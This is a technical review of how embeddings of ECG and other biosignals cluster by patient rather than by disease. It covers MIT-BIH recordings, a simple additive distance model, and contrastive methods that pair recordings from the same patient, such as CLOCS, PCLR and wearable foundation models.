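The classifier performed about as well on the original 256 voltages. In recording 209, for example, its accuracy was 98.7% on the voltages, 98.5% on the UMAP map and 98.8% on the t-SNE map. The waveforms already contained the information that separates types of beat, and the maps mainly made it visible.

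Some recordings contain no arrhythmia. Every beat in recordings 115 and 122 is normal, and the only other annotations mark noise, artefacts and the start of a rhythm. Scores for such recordings count towards the medians but don't measure anything about disease. The scores also depend on labelled beats from the same patient. Vazifeh and Fleischer call the approach label-free because the maps and clusters need no labels, but someone would still have to examine each of a new patient's clusters and decide what it represents.

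Clusters within one person's recording do not always correspond to a diagnosis either. Recording 116 had three clusters of "normal" beats, one of which differed from the main cluster mostly in its lower R and T peaks. A change in the electrode's contact with the skin could also lower these peaks.

In recording 209, premature atrial beats fell into several clusters, and Vazifeh and Fleischer interpreted the waveforms in two of these as signs of severe hypercalcemia (excess calcium in the blood). But blood calcium does not change from one beat to the next, and these beats occurred among ordinary ones in the same half hour. The beats' early timing and the way the window stretches them are more likely explanations for the waveforms' shapes. The clusters in this recording were also poorly separated, with a silhouette score of 0.18 on the UMAP map, compared with 0.72 for recording 207.

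### Recordings 231 and 207

Recording 231 comes from a 72-year-old woman whose heart switched between normal conduction and right bundle branch block. The database labels 314 of her beats as normal and 1,254 as blocked, but the AAMI scheme classes all 1,568 as normal. So on a map coloured by AAMI class, they all look like one patient's normal heartbeats.

Mapped on its own, with lead V1, her recording split into four main clusters. Two contained blocked beats, one contained ordinary beats, and the fourth was almost flat and belonged to the "other" class. The flat cluster is probably a sign of heart disease, though it is labeled in the same class as noise. Khalaf and Mohammed list 427 missed-beat marks in the recording. For nearly 12 minutes, some of the signals from her atria failed to reach the ventricles, and the trace is flat where a beat should have been. Vazifeh and Fleischer attribute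 flat waveforms on the combined map to electrodes that had probably come loose, but PhysioNet rates both signals in this recording as clean throughout.

This changes the meaning of her 99.7% classification score on the UMAP map. Only three of her beats were ectopic, so nearly all the "abnormal" items the classifier found must have been these gaps and other marks, while the blocked beats counted as normal. The map separated two real conduction disorders, but the score reflects only one of them.

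The 89-year-old woman in recording 207 had no beats labeled plain normal. She had 1,457 beats with left bundle branch block and 86 with right bundle branch block, all of which the AAMI classes as "normal". She also had premature beats, escape beats and 472 waves of ventricular flutter, a fast and dangerous rhythm. A map of her recording alone separated many of these types. On the map of all 40 recordings, though, a cluster of her "normal" beats would contain only one patient and only bundle branch block. She has no "normal" beats without a block to compare them with, so we can't tell from her recording which matters more.

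Five other recordings (109, 111, 118, 214 and 232) contain bundle branch block and no plain normal beats. PhysioNet notes that early copies of the database labeled all the blocked beats in recording 214 as plain normal.

Beat labels can also hide conditions other than bundle branch block. The man in recording 221 was in atrial fibrillation for more than 29 of the 30 minutes, yet 2,031 of his beats are labelled normal, because fibrillation is marked with a rhythm label. The man in recording 230 had over 12 minutes of pre-excitation, in which an extra pathway activates part of the ventricles too early and reshapes the QRS complex, yet all but one of his beats are labelled normal.

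### Person, disease or session

Some of the islands that seem to group beats by patient may therefore reflect diseases that only one patient in the collection had. But disease probably isn't the whole explanation. In both leads, the "unknown" beats formed two distinct clusters, and almost all of them came from the two men with pacemakers. If pacing alone had determined where a beat landed, the two men's beats should have formed a single cluster. Something else about the men or their recordings kept them apart, though it could be as simple as a difference in where their pacemaker wires were placed.

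In six recordings (101, 112, 113, 115, 121 and 122), more than 99% of the beats in each have the plain normal label. If beats from these six people separate as clearly as the rest, differences in beat type cannot be the reason. A normal label does not mean the person was healthy, however. PhysioNet notes that part of the trace after the QRS complex is depressed in recording 112, and several of the six were taking heart medication.

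Differences between tape recorders don't explain the islands well. The hospital used nine machines, and 11 of the 40 recordings came from the same one, so those differences cannot separate these 11 from one another. Electrode placement is much harder to rule out. Each person had one half-hour recording, except the man with two, whose recordings came from the same tape. The maps therefore cannot show how much of the separation would remain if the same people were recorded again on another visit.

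The study does show that, in this collection, raw heartbeats lie mostly among other beats from the same half-hour recording, even without a trained model. The same data could help separate the effects of identity and disease, because recordings 212 and 231 each contain both normal beats and beats with right bundle branch block from one person in one session. If the blocked beats in recording 231 lie closer to that woman's own normal beats than to the blocked beats in recordings 118, 212 and 232, then features particular to her and her session affect their position more than the block does. If they lie closer to the other people's blocked beats, the block has the larger effect. Colouring the combined map by AAMI class hides this comparison, because normal and blocked beats get the same colour.

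## Why distances between recordings favour the patient

In the embedding space, the blocked beats in recording 231 may lie closer to the same woman's normal beats or to other people's blocked beats. This depends on how far the block moves a beat and how far apart different people's beats are without the block. A simple additive model makes this comparison exact.

### A model with four terms

Suppose that recording *i* comes from patient *p* and has label *y*. The model writes its embedding as

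$$z_i=\mu+a_p+b_y+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all embeddings. The patient offset $a_p$ is the same in every recording of that patient, and the disease offset $b_y$ is the same for every patient with that label. The noise $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else that changes between recordings. The patient offsets and the noise have mean zero and are independent of each other and of the label. An EEG model called *MENDR* (2025) has a similar structure. During training, it adds a learned vector for each person to the encoder's output before reconstructing the signal, so the encoder can represent less about the person.

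Let *P* be the variance of the patient offsets and *N* the variance of the noise, each summed over all dimensions of the embedding. Let *D* be the squared distance between the offsets of two labels. Subtracting one embedding from another cancels $\mu$ and anything else the two recordings share. The two noise terms always remain, and because they are independent, their variances add up to 2*N* in the expected squared distance. If the patients differ, that adds 2*P*, and if the labels differ, that adds *D*. The last column of the table uses *N* = 1, *P* = 4 and *D* = 1.

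| Pair of recordings | Expected squared distance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same patient, same label | 2*N* | 2 |
| Same patient, different label | 2*N* + *D* | 3 |
| Different patient, same label | 2*N* + 2*P* | 10 |
| Different patient, different label | 2*N* + 2*P* + *D* | 11 |

Two different kinds of beat from one patient are far closer together than two beats of the same kind from different patients. Noise adds the same amount to every pair, so it doesn't affect the order. The order depends on whether *D* is smaller than 2*P*, meaning that the disease moves a recording by less than the typical distance between two people. In the example, *D* would have to rise from 1 to more than 8 to reverse the order. A premature ventricular beat, which can look nothing like the same person's normal beats, might cause a change that large, but a subtle change in the T wave probably wouldn't.

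These are averages, and individual pairs scatter around them. If the variation is spread evenly over 100 dimensions, the scatter is small, and squared distances that average 3 almost never overlap with those that average 10. If the variation is confined to two dimensions and follows a bell curve in each, about a quarter of same-label pairs from different patients will have a squared distance below 3.

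The model also makes grouping by disease look easier than it is, because it assumes that an illness shifts everyone's embedding in the same direction by the same amount. Premature ventricular beats, for example, start in different places in different people, so their shapes differ. If patients' shifts vary around the average shift with variance *C*, two diseased recordings from different patients move apart by a further 2*C*, while a patient's own normal and diseased recordings move apart by only *C*. Lin and colleagues found that the shift from rest to mental arithmetic pointed in only loosely similar directions in different people's EEG embeddings, although noise in each person's estimate would also have reduced the agreement.

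A trained classifier may still separate the two labels despite these distances. With the patient variance and noise spread evenly over 100 dimensions, the standard deviation along the one direction that separates the labels is only about 0.22, while the label averages are 1 apart. A classifier that found this direction could classify new patients with about 99% accuracy. If all the patient variance lay along that direction, the best possible accuracy would be about 60%. The expected distances in the table are the same in both cases.

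### What a clustering algorithm gains

The common clustering algorithm *k*-means divides recordings into *k* groups to minimise the average squared distance from each recording to the centre of its group. With all recordings in one group, this average is *N* + *P* + *D*/4, or 5.25 in the example. The last term is *D*/4 because, with two equally common labels, each label's average lies half the disease shift from the overall average, and squaring the half gives a quarter.

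Grouping the recordings by disease removes *D*/4, which is 0.25, and leaves 5. If every patient has equal numbers of both labels, grouping them by patient removes *P*, which is 4, and leaves 1.25.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because grouping by patient uses as many clusters as there are patients. With only two clusters, *k*-means can still separate patients with tall QRS complexes from patients with short ones. If the offsets are normally distributed, splitting the patients at the mean along one direction removes 2/π, or about 64%, of the patient variance in that direction. This is more than the 0.25 removed by separating the labels once the direction holds about a tenth of *P*. An analyst who asks for two clusters, hoping to separate healthy from diseased patients, may therefore separate them by body type instead.

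### Many recordings per patient

Vazifeh and Fleischer had about 2,400 beats per recording and set UMAP to consider 15 neighbours for each beat, so each beat had about 160 times as many candidates in its own recording as it needed. UMAP first links each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the map so that linked points lie close together. If distances follow the pattern in the table, no link connects beats from different patients, and the graph splits into separate pieces, nearly one per patient. The links then contain no information about which patients resemble each other. In the real data, some neighbours did come from other recordings, since the recording could not always be identified from the map.

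Rare beats are affected most. Suppose a patient has ten premature beats and two thousand normal ones, and we find the 15 nearest neighbours of each premature beat. Nine are the patient's other premature beats. The other six are the patient's normal beats, because they are at a squared distance of about 3, while other patients' premature beats are at about 10. Adding a thousand premature beats from other patients would not change this, since they would still be farther away than the patient's normal beats.

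How much of a recording's neighbour list can come from the same patient depends on how many recordings each patient has. With two per patient, at least 14 of the 15 neighbours must come from other people. Gurnani and colleagues had nearly 18 ECGs per patient available for their atrial fibrillation study, just enough to fill a list of 15, before they kept only one for each patient.

Averaging a patient's recordings also gives one point per person. Averaging *m* recordings reduces the noise variance from *N* to *N*/*m* if the noise is independent between them, but it leaves *P* unchanged.

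### One recording per patient

When each person contributes one recording, a cluster cannot consist of repeat recordings from the same person. Only the last two rows of the table apply, with squared distances of 10 and 11. Disease still makes a difference, but it is small compared with the variation between people, so clusters can form around whatever trait groups people most strongly. Age, sex and build are likely candidates. *Biosignal Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a model for PPG and ECG whose embeddings separate men from women on a UMAP plot and can be used to predict age, explaining 61% of its variance.

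Madrid, Sanghvi and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised ECG Clustering Reveals Distinct Associations with Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Features*, tried to remove these influences before clustering. They took one ECG from each of 51,974 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, none of whom had diagnosed cardiovascular disease. They calculated 241 measurements from each ECG, discarded the redundant ones, and used regression to subtract the average effects of age, sex and body mass index. They then ran *k*-means with four clusters.

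Three of the clusters were about 45% male. The fourth, with 1,253 people, was 70.5% male and on average five years older, despite the adjustment. Its average heartbeat looked clearly abnormal, and Madrid and colleagues excluded it from further analysis because its members might have undiagnosed disease. That may be right, since heart disease is more common in older men. But the regression removes only average differences, so an imbalance could also have arisen if the measurements vary more widely among older men.

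The three larger clusters differed only slightly in heart anatomy. The median mass of the left ventricle was 83.6 grams in one and 79.8 grams in another, while the middle half of the whole population spanned about 31 grams. Within the clusters, anatomy explained at most 10% of the variation in the five ECG measurements that did most to separate them. Four of the five came from leads V1 and V2. In simulations by Mincholé and colleagues, the shape of the QRS complex in these leads depends heavily on the torso and the heart's position. Heart position and electrode placement might therefore explain some of the remaining variation, though most of the measurements concern the heart's electrical recovery, which those simulations may not describe equally well.

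An autoencoder can also pick up a good deal of anatomy from one beat per person. In *Deep representation learning of electrocardiogram reveals biological insights in cardiac phenotypes*, Yeung, van de Leur and colleagues (2025) compressed a typical heartbeat from each of about 41,900 UK Biobank participants into 32 numbers. Together with age and sex, these numbers explained 49% of the variance in left ventricular mass and 47% in wall thickness, but only 14% in ejection fraction, a standard measure of heart function that gives the share of its blood the ventricle pumps out with each beat. Age and sex alone would explain part of the 49%, because men have larger hearts. Still, two people with hearts of very different sizes may well lie further apart in such an embedding than two people whose hearts pump very differently.

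Differences between people can also be medically useful. In *Latent ECG Signatures for the Identification of High-Risk Phenotypes*, Madrid, Artal and colleagues studied 1,928 people with coronary artery disease, using a contrastive encoder pretrained on about 1.6 million ECGs. They averaged three short segments into one embedding per person and found two clusters, similar in age, sex, body mass index and blood pressure. Over four years, 8.9% of the smaller cluster developed atrial fibrillation, compared with 4.3% of the larger one, and 6.6% developed heart failure, compared with 3.5%. Because each person had only one embedding and the clusters were so similar, neither repeat recordings nor the usual demographic differences can explain that result.

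The clusters separated high-risk from low-risk patients less well than the team's earlier clusters, which used standard ECG measurements. With the 194 components ordered from highest to lowest variance, those most strongly linked to later heart failure included numbers 88 and 183. This would fit the idea that distances give little weight to medically important directions, but only 80 people developed heart failure, far too few for a regression with 194 predictors to rank the components reliably.

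*Prognostic Significance and Associations of Neural Network–Derived Electrocardiographic Features* reports three clusters in a much larger study, of 1.8 million patients. Mortality was 6.1% in one cluster and 2.2% in another. Known risk factors explained much of that gap, but after adjustment for them, the first cluster's risk of death was still 20% higher. The encoder was trained on six diagnoses, which probably made disease more prominent in its embeddings than purely unsupervised training would have.

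### Patient and label variance fractions

Variance fractions also compare the effects of patient and label. The patient variance fraction is the share of all variation in the embeddings that lies between patients, and the label variance fraction uses the same formula with labels in place of patients. In the worked example, if every patient has many recordings split equally between the two labels, the patient fraction is 4/5.25, or 76%. The label fraction is 0.25/5.25, or about 5%, and noise makes up the remaining 19%. In real EEG foundation models, Lin and colleagues measured patient fractions many times larger than those for random data.

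The patient and label fractions avoid overlapping only for a state label that occurs in the same proportion in every patient. Each label's average then includes every patient equally, so the patient offsets cancel when the two averages are compared. With a trait label, each patient's average contains the disease offset. The patient fraction in the example becomes 4.25/5.25, or 81%, which includes the 5% that also counts as the label fraction. Because of this overlap, the two can add up to more than 100%, as they would with *N* = 0.1, where they are 98% and 6%. For this reason, Lin and colleagues put more weight on how the label fraction changes during further training than on its absolute size.

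A trait label can also account for a sizeable fraction of the variation even if the disease has no effect. If someone assigned labels to *n* patients at random, the two groups would still differ by chance, and the label would on average account for 1/(*n* − 1) of the variation between patients. That is under 2% for the 65 people in the Alzheimer's dataset but almost 8% for the 14 people Lin and colleagues retained from a stress dataset.

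Lin and colleagues calculated the fractions from five-second windows instead of whole recordings. The Alzheimer's dataset has one recording per person, so whole recordings would have given a patient fraction of 100% with any encoder. Using windows avoids this, but the patient fraction still includes electrode placement and other session effects.

### Clever Hans effects in image models

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Kauffmann and colleagues looked for similar effects in unsupervised image models, in cases where two images get similar embeddings for an irrelevant reason.

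Their medical experiment imitated the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when X-rays of infected patients were scarce. They combined 2,597 negative X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 342 positive and 193 negative ones from a GitHub collection. They trained a classifier on frozen embeddings from PubMedCLIP, a model that learns to match medical images with their captions. No patient appeared in both the training and test data.

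The classifier's overall balanced accuracy was 88.6%. It got every NIH image right, but on the GitHub images its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the negative ones. That rate is based on only 25 images, so the true rate could be quite different. To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, a method that traces the similarity of two embeddings back to pairs of regions in the original images. In their examples, pairs of positive X-rays had similar embeddings because both images had text-like markings.

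They ran larger tests on photographs with three general models. CLIP learns by matching images with text, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by matching altered copies of an image, such as different crops. BiLRP showed that CLIP relied partly on a written logo when comparing garbage trucks, and that all three models focused on the people in photographs of fish. The team then added the logo to every truck image. In a separate test, they rebalanced the fish classes and used only photographs with people. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on each model's embeddings.

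| Model | Trucks: original | Trucks: logo on all | Fish: original | Fish: people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised model | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck test is good evidence of reliance on the logo, because only the logo changed. Removing the parts of CLIP that responded most to text raised its accuracy on the images with logos to 85.0%, almost exactly its accuracy without the logos.

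Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these effects come less from the data than from inductive biases, the preferences built into a model and its training method. Text in an image helps CLIP match it to a caption. A person in the middle of a photograph is likely to survive cropping, so SimCLR and Barlow Twins rely more on people and less on the fish. Because the models differ, the test images alone are unlikely to explain the effects. But CLIP was also trained on different data, image–text pairs from the Internet, so comparing it with the other two changes both the data and the method. The experiments show that the training method matters, but not whether it matters more than the data.

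Another of their experiments is closer to clustering heartbeats. They detected manufacturing defects by measuring, pixel by pixel, how far a product image lay from its nearest neighbours among images of intact products. As with the raw heartbeats, the distance included every measurement, relevant or not, so fine-grained background detail contributed to it. The detector still reached an F1 score of 0.92. When the team switched to a better method of resizing images, which smooths such detail away, the F1 score fell to 0.80 and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the images first raised the F1 score to 0.93.

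### What carries over to biosignals

The arithmetic of distances applies to any embedding, including those of ECGs, but the experiments on images apply less directly. Kauffmann and colleagues didn't test any biosignals, though they expect their analysis to extend easily to other kinds of data. A logo appears in some images and can be pasted into others, whereas every ECG contains information about the patient's body, some of which may be medically relevant.

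It is also uncertain how much training itself enlarges *P* relative to *D*. A common idea is that an encoder trained to rebuild its input will prioritize whatever varies most. This is provable for linear autoencoders, the simplest kind. If a linear autoencoder can keep only *K* numbers per recording, leaving out a direction in the data adds the variance along that direction to its squared error. The best choice is therefore to keep the *K* directions with the most variance, as PCA does. If patients differ mainly along those directions and a disease changes recordings mainly along others, the encoder will keep the patient's identity and lose the disease.

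*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) gives evidence that more complex autoencoders behave similarly, at least early in training. The paper also reports that a network trained on small photographs, reduced to the directions that explain 90% of the variation between pixels, classified 45% of test images correctly. With only the lowest-variance directions, which explain 20% of the variation, it classified 55% correctly. But for images without backgrounds, the high-variance directions were also useful for classification. An ECG has no background in that sense, and some arrhythmias change the waveform so drastically that they may be among its largest sources of variation.

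The heartbeat autoencoder of Yeung and colleagues suggests that small but important features can survive compression and still hardly affect distances. Eleven of the 32 numbers in its compressed representation had variances below 0.001, compared with about 1 for the others. For two of the eleven, each standard deviation increase was associated with a rate of cardiovascular death about a quarter lower, based on 187 deaths. Those two would have almost no effect on an ordinary distance over all 32 numbers unless they were rescaled first.

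For EEG, Lin and colleagues call the preference for high-variance components a conjecture and did not test it separately. One of their results fits it poorly. The model REVE minimises absolute instead of squared errors, which should make large variations less dominant, yet a linear probe identified people more accurately from its embeddings than from those of the other two models. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because REVE differs from those models in several other ways, including its much more varied training data.

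Contrastive training matches the embeddings of two altered copies of a recording instead of reconstructing the signal. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) proves, under simplified conditions, that matching embeddings works better than reconstruction when irrelevant features are strong. This advantage may not extend to removing patient identity, because both copies always come from the same person.

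## Training methods that reward recognising the patient

The choice of positive pair, the two recordings that contrastive training matches, largely determines what the embedding keeps. Two altered copies of one recording share the person, the electrodes and the current heart rhythm. Researchers can also pair two different recordings of the same person, which turns the training task into patient recognition. Several groups have done this because they expect whatever stays constant in a person to be medically useful.

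### The InfoNCE loss

Most of these methods use a loss called InfoNCE. The encoder processes a batch of recordings, and for each recording *i* the loss compares its partner with all the other candidates in the batch:

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{i+}/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

$s_{ik}$ is the cosine similarity of embeddings $i$ and $k$, which runs from −1 to 1, and $s_{i+}$ is the similarity of embedding $i$ to its partner. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity count. The fraction is the partner's share of the total, and the loss approaches zero as that share approaches 1.

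Suppose recording *i* shows patient A in atrial fibrillation, the temperature is 0.1 and the batch contains three other recordings.

| Candidate | Similarity to *i* | exp(*s*/0.1) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A, normal rhythm | 0.8 | 2,981 | 87.9% |
| Patient B, atrial fibrillation | 0.6 | 403 | 11.9% |
| Patient C, normal rhythm | 0.2 | 7 | 0.2% |

If the researchers pair recordings by patient, the partner is A's other recording and the loss is −log 0.879, or 0.13, so training changes the encoder little. If they pair by rhythm, the partner is B's recording and the loss for the same embeddings is −log 0.119, or 2.13. Training will then move A's two recordings apart and bring the two fibrillation recordings together.

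Pairing by patient also separates people who have the same disease. B's recording is more similar to recording *i* than C's is, perhaps because B's recording and *i* both show fibrillation. Training pushes each non-partner away in proportion to its share, so it pushes B's recording about 55 times as hard as C's. At a temperature of 0.04, which some of the models below use, the ratio is about 22,000.

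In the additive model of distances, two recordings of one patient have the same patient offset. If the patient's rhythm changed between them, their disease offsets differ, and training the encoder to match the recordings teaches it to suppress that difference as noise. If the diagnosis is the same in both recordings, information about the diagnosis helps the encoder match them, so training encourages the encoder to keep it.

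### Pairs from the same recording

*CLOCS* (Kiyasseh, Zhu and Clifton, 2021) introduced an early method for ECGs, which has three variants. The first pairs neighbouring segments of a recording, each a few seconds long, the second pairs different leads recorded at the same moment, and the third combines the two. If a patient appears more than once in a batch, the method pairs all of that patient's recordings with one another.

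Kiyasseh and colleagues trained encoders on two public collections, PhysioNet 2020 (6,877 patients) and Chapman (10,646 patients). They fitted linear classifiers for arrhythmias to the frozen embeddings and tested them on other patients. Pairing neighbouring segments gave an AUC of 0.896 on Chapman and 0.715 on PhysioNet 2020. SimCLR, which pairs altered copies of one segment, gave 0.738 and 0.615. The paper states that all three variants beat SimCLR in every such experiment, but pairing leads scored 0.596 on PhysioNet 2020, below SimCLR's 0.615. The advantage of pairing neighbouring segments shrank when the team trained the whole network further on labelled data. In one such test, an encoder trained this way reached 0.830, SimCLR 0.823 and a network without pretraining 0.803.

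Kiyasseh and colleagues also measured distances between embeddings. With SimCLR, distances within and between patients overlapped heavily. Pairing neighbouring segments reduced the distances within patients and separated the two distributions more clearly. They suggest that these tight patient clusters explain the better arrhythmia scores, and that such embeddings could help researchers discover disease subgroups.

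The first suggestion is plausible for these data. Chapman has one ten-second ECG per patient, so even rhythm is a trait label there. Pulling a patient's segments together can't mix two rhythms if the patient has only one. Neighbouring segments also usually have the same rhythm, so representing it helps the encoder match them. According to the paper, recordings made years apart, or at rest and during exercise, would have less in common.

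The suggestion about subgroups is harder to accept because the loss treats any two patients in a batch as a mismatch, even if they have the same disease subtype. It also pushes hardest to separate the patients who look most alike.

### Pairs from different days

Diamant, Reinertsen and colleagues (2022), in *Patient contrastive learning*, paired whole ECGs recorded from the same patient on different occasions. Their method, PCLR, used 3,229,408 ECGs from 404,929 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, after excluding patients with only one ECG. They chose pairs at random, regardless of the time between the two ECGs, which averaged 262 days, or any change in the patient's health.

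Each batch held two ECGs from each of 512 patients, so every ECG had one partner among 1,023 candidates. Knowing the patient's sex rules out about half of them. If a condition appears in 4% of ECGs, knowing that a patient has it rules out nearly all the other patients, but knowing that a patient doesn't have it rules out only about 4%. Even age and sex together would typically leave dozens of candidates, so the encoder also has to learn features that are more specific to each patient.

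For comparison, Diamant and colleagues trained an autoencoder and the combined variant of CLOCS on the same ECGs with the same encoder design. They fitted linear models to each set of embeddings and tested them on 10,000 ECGs from another hospital. The table gives the results with 20,480 labelled training examples. Left ventricular hypertrophy is an increase in the mass of the heart's main pumping chamber. *R*² is the share of the variance in age that the model explains.

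| Label | Measure | Autoencoder | CLOCS | PCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Age | *R*² | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Left ventricular hypertrophy | F1 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Atrial fibrillation | F1 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

PCLR was best on sex and age and close to the best on hypertrophy, all of which change slowly or not at all. On atrial fibrillation, CLOCS scored higher than PCLR with every amount of training data, from 0.68 against 0.60 with 640 labels to 0.80 against 0.70 with 20,480. Diamant and colleagues attribute PCLR's strong results to the stable features shared by a patient's ECGs, and warn that it may be at a disadvantage when fibrillation comes and goes.

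This is the best available comparison of the two kinds of pair, but they differ in more than the time gap. CLOCS also paired different leads, so its training rewarded the encoder less for keeping the voltage differences that doctors use to recognise hypertrophy. That could explain its score of 0.27. An encoder can also represent hypertrophy without any patient pairs, since the autoencoder scored 0.49, but with only 640 labels it scored 0.25 and PCLR scored 0.36.

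PCLR still scores 0.70 for fibrillation, far above the autoencoder's 0.24. Some patients are in fibrillation permanently, so both of their ECGs show it, and Diamant and colleagues also point to inherited features that make fibrillation more likely. They would have to test PCLR on patients with ECGs both in and out of fibrillation to separate these explanations from real detection of the rhythm.

More recent work on patient pairs for hospital ECGs includes *Enhancing Contrastive Learning-based Electrocardiogram Pretrained Model with Patient Memory Queue* (Sun, Yang and Dong, 2025), which adds a memory queue intended to supply more comparisons within each patient.

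### Watches and beds

Wearable devices record each person repeatedly, so they supply many pairs of recordings from the same person. In *Large-Scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals*, Abbaspourazad, Elachqar and colleagues (2023) trained two encoders at Apple on data from a study of Apple Watch users. The PPG encoder used about 19.9 million one-minute segments from 141,207 people, and the ECG encoder used about 3.7 million half-minute segments from 106,643. The team paired different segments from the same participant and distorted them by cutting out parts, adding noise or warping time.

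In the same study, encoders trained on pairs of segments from the same participant gave better predictions of age and sex than encoders trained on pairs of altered copies of the same segment. With participant pairs, a linear model predicted age from PPG with an average error of 3.19 years, compared with 6.60 years for altered copies. From ECGs, the errors were 6.33 and 9.01 years. The AUC for sex was 0.993 with participant pairs and 0.870 with altered copies for PPG, and 0.951 and 0.854 for ECG.

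These gains are large, but the tests were unlikely to reveal a loss of information about a person's current state. The other targets were body mass index and answers to questions such as whether the participant had ever had asthma, which don't change from one segment to the next. In the main tests, the team also averaged all of each participant's embeddings before making a prediction.

In a t-SNE map of 200 segments from ten people, the segments clustered by participant, and the ECG clusters were denser than the PPG clusters. To check this without the map, Abbaspourazad and colleagues calculated a dispersion ratio for each of the 256 numbers in the embedding, dividing the variability within participants by the variability across them. If both are variances, and the variability across participants is measured between their averages, a ratio of *r* corresponds to a patient variance fraction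 of 1/(1 + *r*). The ratios were lower for ECG, so each person's ECGs were more alike relative to the differences between people. The InfoNCE loss was also lower for ECG, even though the team had distorted the ECGs more strongly to make the task harder.

Yet the ECG embeddings predicted age, sex and most health conditions less well than the PPG embeddings. A PPG encoder trained on about as many segments as the ECG encoder also did better, so the larger PPG dataset does not explain the difference. How well an embedding recognises people is therefore a poor guide to how much it contains about their health, at least when comparing different signals.

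Kjaer, Han and colleagues (2026) applied much the same method in *BCG-FM* to recordings from an Eight Sleep bed sensor, which uses ballistocardiography (BCG) to measure the body's small recoil with each heartbeat. They trained on about 2.04 million hours of recordings from 136,575 people (2.75 million hours and 145,985 people including the evaluation data). Each pair was two one-minute windows from the same person, recorded on different nights at most 90 days apart. A batch never contained the same person twice, so an extra loss term that pushed each embedding away from its nearest neighbour always pushed it away from a different person's.

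The closest match to an embedding came from the same user 92.5% of the time. Some of these matches may be due to the bed, since a user's mattress and sensor usually stay the same from night to night. The embeddings also predicted age with an average error of 3.26 years. Adding them to age, sex and body mass index raised the AUC from 0.786 to 0.852 for diabetes and from 0.774 to 0.810 for high blood pressure.

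The results for intermittent heart rhythms were much worse. For self-reported irregular heartbeat, the embeddings alone had an AUC of 0.479, slightly below chance. In an outside dataset of 85 people, the AUC was 0.657 for premature ventricular beats but 0.285 for premature atrial beats. This would be expected if pairing nights removed information about passing events, but there are other explanations. The classifiers used one average per person, which would dilute a few odd beats, and a bed sensor may not pick up atrial beats well. The test design may also contribute to an AUC as low as 0.285. Kjaer and colleagues left out one person at a time, and leaving out someone with the condition makes it slightly rarer in the training data, which can push the AUC below 0.5 when the embeddings contain no information about the condition.

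Larger batches make the recognition task harder because they contain more people to tell apart. When the batch grew from 384 to 4,096 pairs, the share of correct identity matches rose from 90.0% to 92.5%, and the error of a linear model for age fell from 4.37 to 3.80 years. Kjaer and colleagues report that the error for body mass index barely changed, from 2.303 to 2.299.

The PPG and ECG model in *Biosignal Fingerprinting* was trained using both same-patient pairs and reconstruction. The training data were 3.41 million ten-second segments of simultaneous PPG and ECG from intensive care and surgery. A segment's partners included the other signal from the same moment and either signal from the same person at another time. The encoder's output also had to contain enough information to reconstruct masked parts of both signals.

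From ECGs alone, its frozen embeddings separated five rhythm and conduction classes with an AUC of 0.974, compared with 0.978 for ECG-FM, a specialised ECG model, and 0.905 for SimCLR. So training with patient pairs doesn't have to erase information about rhythm. The reconstruction task probably helps, because rebuilding a segment requires information about its heart rate and waveform. The classes are also fairly easy to tell apart. Two are just a slow and a fast heartbeat, and a general time-series forecasting model scored 0.955.

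For high blood pressure, the embeddings reached an AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.857 for SimCLR. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers do not describe keeping patients separate between the training and test data of the final classifiers, although they did keep the pretraining patients out of the evaluation data. Blood pressure diagnoses are trait labels, so if the same patients appeared in both the training and test data, recognising them would raise the score. The researchers also compare the embeddings to biometric fingerprints but report no test of whether the embeddings can identify anyone.

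### Is patient identity useful information?

Supporters of patient pairs argue that stable personal features carry medical information, and Diamant and colleagues give sex, genetics and slowly progressing disease as examples. The results for age, sex, hypertrophy and diabetes support this argument. Abbaspourazad and colleagues also found that their PPG embeddings almost always predicted health conditions better than demographic data and heart rate did, so the embeddings contain information beyond age and sex.

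By contrast, Jeong, Yun and Adam (2024), in *Finding "Good Views" of Electrocardiogram Signals for Inferring Abnormalities in Cardiac Condition*, argue for pairing different people who have something relevant in common. In this work, which began as a class project in 2021, they trained encoders on the Chapman dataset with several kinds of pair, then tested how well a linear classifier could separate normal rhythm, slow rhythm, fast rhythm, and atrial fibrillation or flutter.

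| What the pair has in common | AUC |
|---|---|
| Same ECG, different leads | 0.889 |
| Same ECG, different times | 0.830 |
| Same ECG, altered copies (SimCLR) | 0.896 |
| Age group and sex | 0.881 |
| Similar ECG measurements | 0.942 |
| Rhythm and heart condition labels | 0.993 |

Jeong and colleagues conclude that embeddings that ignore a patient's identity are at least as powerful as patient-specific ones. However, the two best methods had a large advantage because they used information about the rhythms that the classifier later had to predict. One used the rhythm labels themselves. The other used measurements that included the atrial and ventricular rates, which nearly define a slow or fast rhythm. The only method that paired different patients without such information matched them by age and sex alone, and it did slightly worse than SimCLR.

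The study also did not pair ECGs taken from one person on different days, because each patient in Chapman has only one. It therefore does not test PCLR or the methods used for watches and beds. Its ranking of the methods it did test is also uncertain. On the same collection, Kiyasseh and colleagues found that pairing neighbouring segments scored 0.896 and SimCLR 0.738, whereas Jeong and colleagues found that SimCLR scored 0.896 and pairing neighbouring segments 0.830. The choice of encoder, leads or distortions must matter a good deal.

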